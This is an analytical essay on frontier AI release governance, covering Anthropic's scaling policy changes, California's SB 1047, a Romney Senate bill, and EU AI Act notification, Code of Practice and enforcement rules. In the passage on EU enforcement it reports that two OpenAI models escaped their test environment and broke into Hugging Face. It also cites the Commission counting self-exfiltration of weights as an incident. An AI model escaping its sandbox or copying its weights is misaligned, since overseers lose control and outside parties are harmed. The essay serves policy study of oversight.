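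Version 3.0 didn't require this restriction, because its thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Version 2.2 listed cyberattacks only as a subject for further study and allowed Anthropic to test for them after release. The company's decision in April 2026 was closer to its first policy, from 2023, than to the one in force. The 2023 policy was broader, because any model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse would have reached ASL-3. Experts had to test areas including cybersecurity, and Anthropic could in limited cases give vetted users access to dangerous capabilities.

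The case reflects well on the company's judgment and less well on lists of thresholds drawn up in advance. It also means the public was relying on that judgment rather than a promise.

### Who checks, and what a broken promise costs

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If they want to go ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the Risk Report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review.

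Otherwise an outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days, but it doesn't have to wait for them or accept their advice. Another outside party checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures, though not whether its decisions were sound. Employees can report violations anonymously, and at least 200 of them see the Risk Reports without redactions. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance saw the unredacted versions.

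In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had broken its own rules in small ways. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. The company judged the risk to be minimal and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The change may well have improved the tests, but it also relaxed the deadline Anthropic had missed.

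A developer can rewrite a larger promise instead of breaking it. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* after consulting the trust, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require safety frameworks, but Anthropic addresses those requirements in a separate document, so the policy remains voluntary.

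The remaining consequence is damage to a company's reputation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. Investors don't necessarily punish caution. When Anthropic announced a six-week delay in November 2026, its shares rose, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the delay might be extended.

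### Should a developer be able to change its pledge?

The case for some flexibility is strong. Anthropic wrote its first policy when models were essentially chat programs, and a company that had frozen its tests in 2023 would now be running the wrong ones. Thresholds also turned out to be less clear than expected. By 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

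A single company may also be unable to implement some of the higher safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which found that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its pledge by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet. It argued that this would have undermined the point of the policy, and openly retreating from the pledge is indeed more honest.

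These are good reasons to revise tests and safeguards, but weaker reasons to revise what happens when a model fails. A company can replace an outdated test and still promise not to release a model that fails the new one. The laboratory trial fell behind because Anthropic and its rivals kept releasing models while it ran, which a completion gate is meant to prevent. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the old policy's safeguards as those needed to keep risk at an acceptable level, and under that policy the company was to wait if such a safeguard proved impossible.

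The argument about rivals is more serious, because a company that pauses alone could leave the frontier to less careful companies. But Anthropic knew about competition in 2023 and could have made its pledge conditional from the start. The unconditional promise earned it trust that a conditional one might not have, and it withdrew the promise before the situation it feared arose. Anthropic would prefer that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

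## 2024: The first bills to make release conditional on safety

In 2024, governments began trying to take the release decision away from developers. India's attempt, which lasted two weeks, began on March 1, when the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users any "under-testing / unreliable" AI model. In its advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), the ministry also told platforms to label such models as fallible and to report within 15 days. A general election was near, and the advisory followed an answer that Google's Gemini chatbot had given a journalist about the prime minister, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024).

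The advisory didn't specify how much testing was enough, what a platform should submit or how soon officials had to answer. *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) recounts that startups warned the rule could put them out of business and favor bigger companies. A minister then wrote on X that it applied only to large platforms, although the text didn't exempt smaller ones. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* adds that such advisories aren't binding under Indian law, so it was also unclear what would happen to a platform that didn't ask for permission.

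On March 15 the ministry issued a replacement that dropped the requirements for permission and a report. Platforms could now offer an untested model if they labeled its output as possibly unreliable. The ministry had demanded permission before working out how to decide whether to grant it, and labeling was the part platforms could do without the government's help. A label may keep users from trusting wrong answers, but it doesn't prevent them from using the model to help with an attack.

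### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, proposed a safety standard without requiring a permit. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and both houses had passed it by August 29. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, if that computing power cost over $100 million. It also covered new versions of those models if the further training cost over $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

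The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition covered other harms of similar gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

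Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and be able to shut down every copy under its control. It would also have had to write a safety and security protocol, much like the frameworks several companies already had, and publish it with any necessary redactions. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place.

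SB 1047's deployment condition would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The ban would also have applied to the developer's own use of the model for anything except training, evaluation and complying with the law, which would have covered most internal deployment.

No official would have had to approve a release. The developer would have judged the risk itself and sent the state's attorney general a signed statement up to 30 days after first using or releasing the model. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. No release would have been held up by a late official review, but the attorney general might not have learned of a bad decision until the model was already in use.

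If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could fine the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the fine for a first violation could be at most $10 million. The court could also award damages or order the developer to stop.

### What changed between April and August

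The version that the California Legislature was considering in April was stricter.

| | April 2024 | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or enough to match the performance of such a model from 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
| What the protocol had to provide | "Reasonable assurance" against dangerous abilities or the harm they could do | Reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk |
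| Tests | Named in advance, with the results that would rule out danger | A testing procedure described in advance |
| What unreasonable risk ruled out | Starting training, and commercial, public or widespread use | Release and most internal use |
| Lying to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties |
| State body | A new Frontier Model Division | A Board of Frontier Models and an existing agency |

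Anthropic had a large part in the later changes to the bill. In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill as it stood. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state sue over a company's precautions before any harm had occurred. The company argued that nobody knew the best precautions yet. As evidence, it said its leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first product launch under it still "uncovered many ambiguities". It wanted developers to choose their own safety protocols and to share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

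The legislature accepted many of these amendments. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) described the biggest one as greatly weakening the bill by stopping the attorney general from suing until critical harm had happened or was imminent. The final text restricts fines in roughly that way, but the attorney general could still have asked a court to order a developer to comply before any harm. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told the governor that it still worried about this power, although it now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

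The amendments also made the bill less definite by removing two provisions. Under the April version, a developer would have named the test results it considered good enough and could have checked its model against them. It could also have claimed an exemption for a model that was weaker on every relevant benchmark than one known to be harmless. Anthropic had good reasons for wanting looser rules on tests, since training can take months and a company can't list every useful test before it starts. But a bill with fewer fixed tests relies more on someone's judgment of what is reasonable.

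### How a developer could know that a risk was unreasonable

SB 1047 didn't define "unreasonable risk". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide favorable to the bill, explained it as a risk that "a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which would have given developers little guidance.

The standard is less specific than a checklist or a waiting period, much as a duty to drive carefully is less specific than a speed limit. What counts as careful depends on the rain and the traffic and, after a crash, on what a judge or jury thinks.

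If a law requires only an official list of tests and a 30-day wait, a developer that has completed both can launch a model even if a tester finds a new way to misuse it the day before. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to consider whether the discovery made the risk unreasonable and, if it did, hold the model back. A standard like this can cover dangers that legislators didn't think of, but a developer can never be sure that it has met it.

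Critics concentrated on that uncertainty. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* warned of a "huge gray zone" that would paralyze many teams, and *SB 1047 is amended* still found "murky compliance standards" after the August changes. AEI's *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* brought up the Learned Hand test, named after an American judge, which is one way to decide whether someone was careless. A person should take a precaution if:

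B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss it might prevent, and P is the probability of that loss. When a precaution only makes the loss less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

Suppose three more months of testing would cost a developer $60 million in lost sales and make a $500 million cyberattack less likely. If testing would cut the probability of the attack by 20 percentage points, it would prevent an expected $100 million of damage, so the company should do it. If it would cut the probability by only 2 points, it would prevent an expected $10 million, and launching now would be reasonable. The break-even point is a reduction of 12 points. For a catastrophe costing $50 billion, it is about a tenth of a point. No developer in 2024 could estimate the probability of a catastrophe that precisely, so two careful companies could do this calculation honestly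 and reach opposite conclusions.

Under the bill, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered how good its protocol was, how faithfully it had followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive". The comparison with similar developers would have made a developer's legal position depend partly on its rivals. If the whole industry had weakened its protocols, a weak one would have compared better, although a court could still have found the entire industry careless.

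Supporters replied that everyone in California already has a duty to take reasonable care, and that anyone who doesn't can be liable for the resulting harm. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, pointed out that the final bill didn't require anyone to "prove" a model safe. *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real* argued that a flexible standard was the right choice because AI safety had no bright-line rules yet. Brookings noted that even the earlier wording, "reasonable assurance", explicitly did not mean certainty, despite opponents' claims that developers would have to guarantee the safety of every possible use.

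This is a good answer to the charge that the bill demanded the impossible, but only a partly convincing answer to the charge of uncertainty. The existing duty mostly matters after someone has been hurt, when a court knows what went wrong and can ask whether a careful company would have prevented it. SB 1047's ban would have applied on the day of release, so a developer would have had to predict what a court would later think of a risk that might never materialize. Developers already made that judgment at every launch, though, and the bill would have let someone else question it.

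The Institute for Law & AI considered the bill's rules reasonable but wanted strict liability as well, at least for harm from a model's unpredictable abilities or uncontrollable behavior. A developer would then have to pay for such harm however careful it had been, so nobody would need to decide whether its care was reasonable. This would give companies a reason to delay a launch that looked dangerous, without forbidding it.

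Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, argued that the bill's shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, because developers can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. In the final bill, the requirement covered only models that the developer controlled. Li's broader worry that the bill would harm open-source AI was better founded. Brookings reported that determined people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that knew this and published a dangerous model anyway would have struggled to persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care.

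### Newsom's veto

The bill divided people who usually agree about technology. CalMatters (2024) reported that Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported it and Meta opposed it. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker that "substantial problems" remained after the August amendments. Senator Scott Wiener's office called the bill "light touch" in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

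Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. His main objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

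Newsom was right about the gap. The state could have updated the computing threshold from 2027, but it couldn't have lowered the $100 million minimum, so a dangerous model that cost less would have stayed outside the law. The minimum was a concession to people who worried about small companies. The April draft would have covered a cheaper model that performed as well as a large one, though probably not a small specialized model.

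His point about basic functions is weaker. A general-purpose model that summarizes emails for one customer may help another build a weapon, and its developer releases both abilities at once. A rule based only on the model's intended use would not cover what the second customer does with it.

In his veto message, Newsom didn't mention the unreasonable-risk standard or the danger of delaying useful products. He agreed that there was a problem to solve, writing that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and might have to act alone if Congress didn't. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* quoted Wiener's complaint that Newsom had faulted the bill for doing both too little and too much. Newsom also appointed a group of experts, including Li, to advise on workable rules. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied on disclosure instead of what Anthropic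 later called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

### A federal office with a veto

On December 19, 2024, U.S. Senator Mitt Romney and a bipartisan group of four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with a Senate-confirmed head and an authorized budget of $50 million. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or built for fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The office could have considered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

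The office would have had a year to design a standard evaluation and a scoring guide. The evaluation would have compared what the same person could do with and without the model. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to run this evaluation, submit the results and give written notice. These requirements were much clearer for developers than those in SB 1047, although the office would still have had to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient.

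The office could then decide whether to review the model. A review had to end within 90 days of the office accepting the notice, and the office had to tell the developer the result within another five days. If the office found that the developer hadn't sufficiently reduced the risks, it could prohibit the release, with an explanation. The developer could ask for a second review, also limited to 90 days, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who had 90 days to decide. A developer that failed the first review and passed the second might have waited 190 days, plus the time needed to improve the model. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model faced up to ten years in prison, and companies that broke the rules faced fines of up to $1 million a day.

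But the bill banned the release of a model only after the office had prohibited it. No clause expressly banned release while the office was still deciding, so a company could have submitted its results and launched the model the next day. If the company had published the weights, a prohibition 80 days later would have come too late.

The bill would have let the Secretary close this gap with regulations setting timelines for the evaluation and notice. Without them, the 90 days were only a deadline for officials, which neither made developers wait 90 days nor let them release a model once the 90 days had passed. The bill also left open what would happen if the office missed its deadline.

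AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists no action on the bill after its introduction. The bill expired 15 days after it was introduced, when the congressional term ended on January 3, 2025.

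## 2024 to 2026: Notification and reporting duties in the European Union

SB 1047 and Romney's bill both failed, but the European Union had already passed a law that covers frontier models. The AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, is milder than either American bill because it doesn't require developers to get permission for a release or wait a set number of days. Developers must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive branch, that a powerful model is coming, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents.

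These duties began on August 2, 2025. The Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2, 2026, as Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Developers of models that were on the EU market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent.

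Developers can't easily apply that definition to a model they haven't trained yet, so the Act adds a presumption based on computing power. It presumes that a model belongs to the class if its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and SB 1047. A common rule of thumb for estimating the number is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments a model processes. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens, the result is about 4.1 × 10^25, four times the threshold.

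The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which computing power counts toward the threshold. A developer includes fine-tuning and the generation of private training data, even data it threw away. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model from which it distilled the new one. A company that imitates a rival's model could therefore get strong capabilities and stay below the threshold. The Commission would then have to notice the model and designate it.

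Estimates of training compute may be off by up to 30%, so a developer that reports 8.0 × 10^24 operations might use 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. The Commission therefore expects developers with estimates below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute use.

A developer can argue in its notice that its model doesn't belong in the class, for example because forecasts show it far behind the best models. The Commission doesn't accept the argument that safeguards make a highly capable model harmless, since the classification concerns the risk those safeguards are supposed to reduce. The duties continue to apply while officials consider the developer's argument.

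### When the notification clock starts

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks run from the day the model meets the condition or the day "it becomes known that it will be met", whichever comes first.

The second of these dates usually sets the deadline, because a company has to reserve computing power before a large training run and so knows roughly how much it will use. In the guidelines, the Commission asks developers to estimate this amount before the main pretraining run begins and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is over the threshold. The two-week period can therefore start before the model exists. If a developer expects to stay below the threshold but later decides to train for longer, the period starts when it learns that it will cross the threshold.

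The Commission asks for little in the notice beyond the estimated number of operations, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer calculated it. A notice sent before training can't include test results, and the guidelines don't ask for a launch date or a plan for safeguards.

The guidelines also treat everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run as the same model. A company may release several versions from one run, using further post-training to make each more capable than the last. One notice would apparently cover them all, so the Commission might not receive a new notice under Article 52 before a major upgrade.

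If a developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk and fine the developer. The Commission must also publish a list of these models, with exceptions for trade secrets.

### Documents and risk duties

Article 53 requires developers of all general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give companies that build products on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Annex XI lists the required contents of the documentation, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, training methods, data, computing power and energy use. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must also include its evaluation methods and results and describe any adversarial testing.

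The developer has to keep this file up to date but has to give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, only on request. The developer can therefore release the model without any official having read the file. Under certain conditions, developers of open-source models don't have to keep such documentation, but this exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

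Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack

The Commission interprets these duties as applying throughout the model's lifecycle, from the start of pretraining. It counts cyberattacks and theft of the weights as serious incidents, including cases where a model copies its own weights out of secure storage.

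Article 55 doesn't specify how many tests are enough or how low the risk must be, and it doesn't expressly require developers to finish the tests before a release. The details are in a separate document that developers can choose whether to sign.

### The Code of Practice

The European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) on July 10, 2025. Independent experts led the drafting. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, called the code's Safety and Security chapter "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

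OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code that summer. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land reported, complaining that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. The Commission suggests that companies in this position compare their own measures with the Code's, and warns that they may get more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to the Code, and may reduce fines for those that do.

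#### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment covering at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large numbers of people or of important decision-makers. For each danger, the signatory sets measurable levels of capability, including at least one the model hasn't reached, and explains how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for flaws in the tests and safeguards.

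The developer may "only proceed" with development, release or use if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, assess the model again, and hold back, restrict or withdraw it as necessary. This completion gate has no time limit and also covers internal use. The commitment has no exception for companies whose rivals are less careful. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind, but as a signatory it must still find a model's risks acceptable before proceeding.

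The weakness is that the developer both defines "acceptable" and applies the definition. In principle, it could write a definition that makes allowance for what rivals have already released. It would have to justify that choice in its safety framework, which the AI Office can read unredacted.

A signatory must obtain the necessary internal approvals for this framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to it. The two-week minimum applies to the company's general policy, not to the tests of a particular model, so a developer that already has an approved framework from an earlier model doesn't need to wait another two weeks for the next one.

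#### The model report

The developer presents the evidence about a particular model in a Safety and Security Model Report. It must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, what could make that conclusion wrong and how it decided to proceed. It must also include the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and any available reports by outside evaluators.

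The AI Office must have access to this report "by the time they place a model on the market", so a developer can send it on launch day. The developer can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and has received an interim report. The interim report must give the reasons for proceeding and any important changes to the risks. It need not include the full test results, so officials might not see those until three weeks after the public starts using the model.

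One timing rule is stricter for later changes. If a developer deliberately changes a model so much that its old safety argument no longer holds, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It then has five business days to give officials the update, or longer with the same extension. Developers must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

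#### Time for evaluators

The Code requires developers to give both internal and outside evaluators enough time to design, run and analyze their tests. Samwald and colleagues give 20 business days or more as an example for most kinds of risk and test. This isn't a fixed minimum, so a developer could argue that a simple test needs less time.

SecureBio submitted its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra on the 15th weekday of its access to the model, counting the first day. OpenAI may still have complied with the Code, since the Code's 20 days include designing the tests, and evaluators can do some of that before they have the model.

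A signatory must use outside evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment, or the signatory searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A signatory that finds no one may still release the model but must take the extra uncertainty into account. This second exception is understandable, because the Commission acknowledged in its 2025 guidelines that the field of outside evaluation was still developing and that evaluators' methods might be inconsistent.

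### From forecast to release

Suppose a company that has signed the Code plans the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example as its first model in this class. It makes its forecast on January 4, 2027, and takes all the time allowed at each step. Pretraining takes 12 weeks and uses nearly all of the computing power. The dates ignore public holidays.

| Date in 2027 | Event | What must exist | The AI Office's part |
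|---|---|---|---|
| January 4 | The developer forecasts 4.1 × 10^25 operations | The estimate | None |
| January 18 | Two weeks have passed | The notice to the Commission | Receives the notice |
| February 1 | Pretraining starts | Measures to assess and reduce risk during training | None |
| February 15 | Four weeks have passed since the notice | A confirmed safety framework | None |
| February 22 | Five more business days have passed | Access to the framework for the AI Office | Receives the framework |
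| May 3 | Outside evaluators start work | Adequate access, information and resources for them | None |
| May 28 | Their 20 business days end | Their findings | None |
| June 4 | The developer decides that the risks are acceptable | A completed risk assessment | None |
| June 15 | Release in the EU | The model report | Receives the report |
| July 6 | An extension of 15 business days would end | The full report, if only the interim one was ready in June | Must have considered the developer to be acting in good faith |
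| December 15 | Six months have passed since release | An updated report, if the model is still among the developer's most capable | Receives the update |

The developer could still release the model on June 15 even if no one at the AI Office had read these documents. Only the extension depends on the office's opinion, and it concerns the paperwork for a model that is already on sale.

Training would pass 10^25 operations about three weeks into the run, around February 21. If the Act had required notice only after a model crossed the threshold, the deadline would have been in early March, seven weeks later than in the table. The early notice gives the AI Office almost five months before the launch. But in January officials learn only how big the model will be, and the developer has until June to send its evidence that the model is safe.

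### The Commission's powers since August 2026

To fill that gap, the Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether the developer is complying if the information it received isn't enough. According to a summary by the law firm Sorainen (2026), a regulation of July 20, 2026, set out the procedure, including access to models through their programming interfaces.

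Article 93 allows the Commission to request changes from the developer, including new safeguards. It can also request that the developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make any resulting promises legally binding.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million.

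The Commission's ability to use all of these powers before a release is less certain. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that it can evaluate models before they come out. The guidelines support this view because they mention requests for access throughout a model's life, which the Commission counts from the start of pretraining. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could argue that an unreleased model is exempt, and the guidelines wouldn't settle the matter because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

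The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, didn't change the notification duty; the official text of Article 52, updated to July 27, has no amended passages. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Those rules concern particular uses of AI, not frontier models as such. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published before the package passed, predicted that the delay would not directly affect the powers in Articles 91 to 93, which took effect on the original date.

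### What the Commission has done with them

The AI Office began this work with a small team. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Three days later, McNeil (2026) counted 38 in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. Lawfare cited a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

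The first dispute concerned an incident rather than a launch. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post and wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the Act. If both accounts are right, the disagreement is about whether OpenAI notified the EU early enough.

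The Code normally gives a signatory up to five days to report such an incident after it learns that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Signatories must report these incidents even if the model hasn't been released, so this part of the Code covers dangers that a rule about launches would not.

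On August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. Officials now expected companies to have their documentation ready, and developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies had received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the questions were about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but didn't name the companies.

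On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "it is high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

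The known steps up to early December 2026 were requests and warnings, none of which held back a release. Many of the models that the requests concerned were already in use when the requests went out.

The AI Office has also opened complaint channels for the public, companies that build on the models, and whistleblowers. These may be important for checking decisions that companies judge for themselves under the Code. For example, an employee can tell officials that managers changed the definition of an acceptable risk shortly before a launch, which the company might leave out of its model report.

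### Does early notice give the AI Office leverage?

A critic can fairly say that these duties don't make a developer wait for anyone else's approval before releasing a model. A company can notify on time, define its own acceptable risk, find that its model meets the definition and send the evidence on launch day. While people are already using the model, the AI Office has to read the report, decide whether an evaluation is needed, carry one out and hear the company's side before the Commission orders a withdrawal.

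A regulator can arguably influence a launch without having to approve it. The AI Office encourages developers to cooperate informally during training, and a developer that hears officials' concerns then knows it may have to withdraw the model after release. A withdrawal would be far more disruptive than a delay, because customers would already depend on the model.

Suppose the developer in the example expects to earn €2 billion a year from EU customers, and officials have raised a concern that would take two weeks to resolve. Waiting would cost about €77 million in lost sales. If the company launches anyway and the Commission makes it withdraw the model for six months, it loses €1 billion. Even without counting a possible fine, the company should resolve the concern first if it thinks the chance of a withdrawal is above 7.7%. At a 2% chance, the expected loss from a withdrawal is only €20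 million, so launching on time would be more profitable.

The Commission's leverage therefore depends on whether developers believe it would act. It has a few dozen staff for this work and has imposed no known restrictions so far, so many companies could reasonably put the chance of action below 7.7%. A single forced withdrawal would change that estimate across the industry.

The Act also has an advantage over a lapse rule, because the Commission's power to restrict a model doesn't expire after a set number of days. The Commission can therefore still act on a problem that the AI Office finds after the model's release. Developers can release a model before the AI Office finishes its work, so an overworked office doesn't delay harmless models.

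This approach suits models that stay on the developer's servers and dangers that become visible gradually, because withdrawing the model can still prevent most of the harm. It works poorly for published weights, or for a model that could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack in its first week. It also directly protects only the European market. If a company launched in the United States first, a European restriction wouldn't stop an attacker there from using the model against a European hospital.

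The AI Office could reduce these problems without a new law by requesting draft test results a few weeks before a planned launch. If a developer refused, arguing that an unreleased model is exempt, the Court of Justice could decide whether the Commission's powers begin before release.

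## 2025: How much time evaluators had before release

An evaluator who gets a model only days before launch may have no time to investigate a strange result or check that the developer has fixed it. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* added that evaluators sometimes got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester called this "reckless". Some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

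When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. This didn't address the complaint about testing time, because a company can make a launch depend on test results and still give testers only a few days to produce them.

OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models later that month. It reported in the system card that METR had worked on them over 15 days and that the American and British government institutes had both tested the models' biological abilities. Outside biological testing had therefore continued, but this doesn't show how rigorous OpenAI's own tests were.

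Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card, which critics told Fortune (2025) broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google published a card three weeks later, and an AI governance expert called it "meager", Fortune reported. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said it would publish a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. It considered the version people were already using to be a preview.

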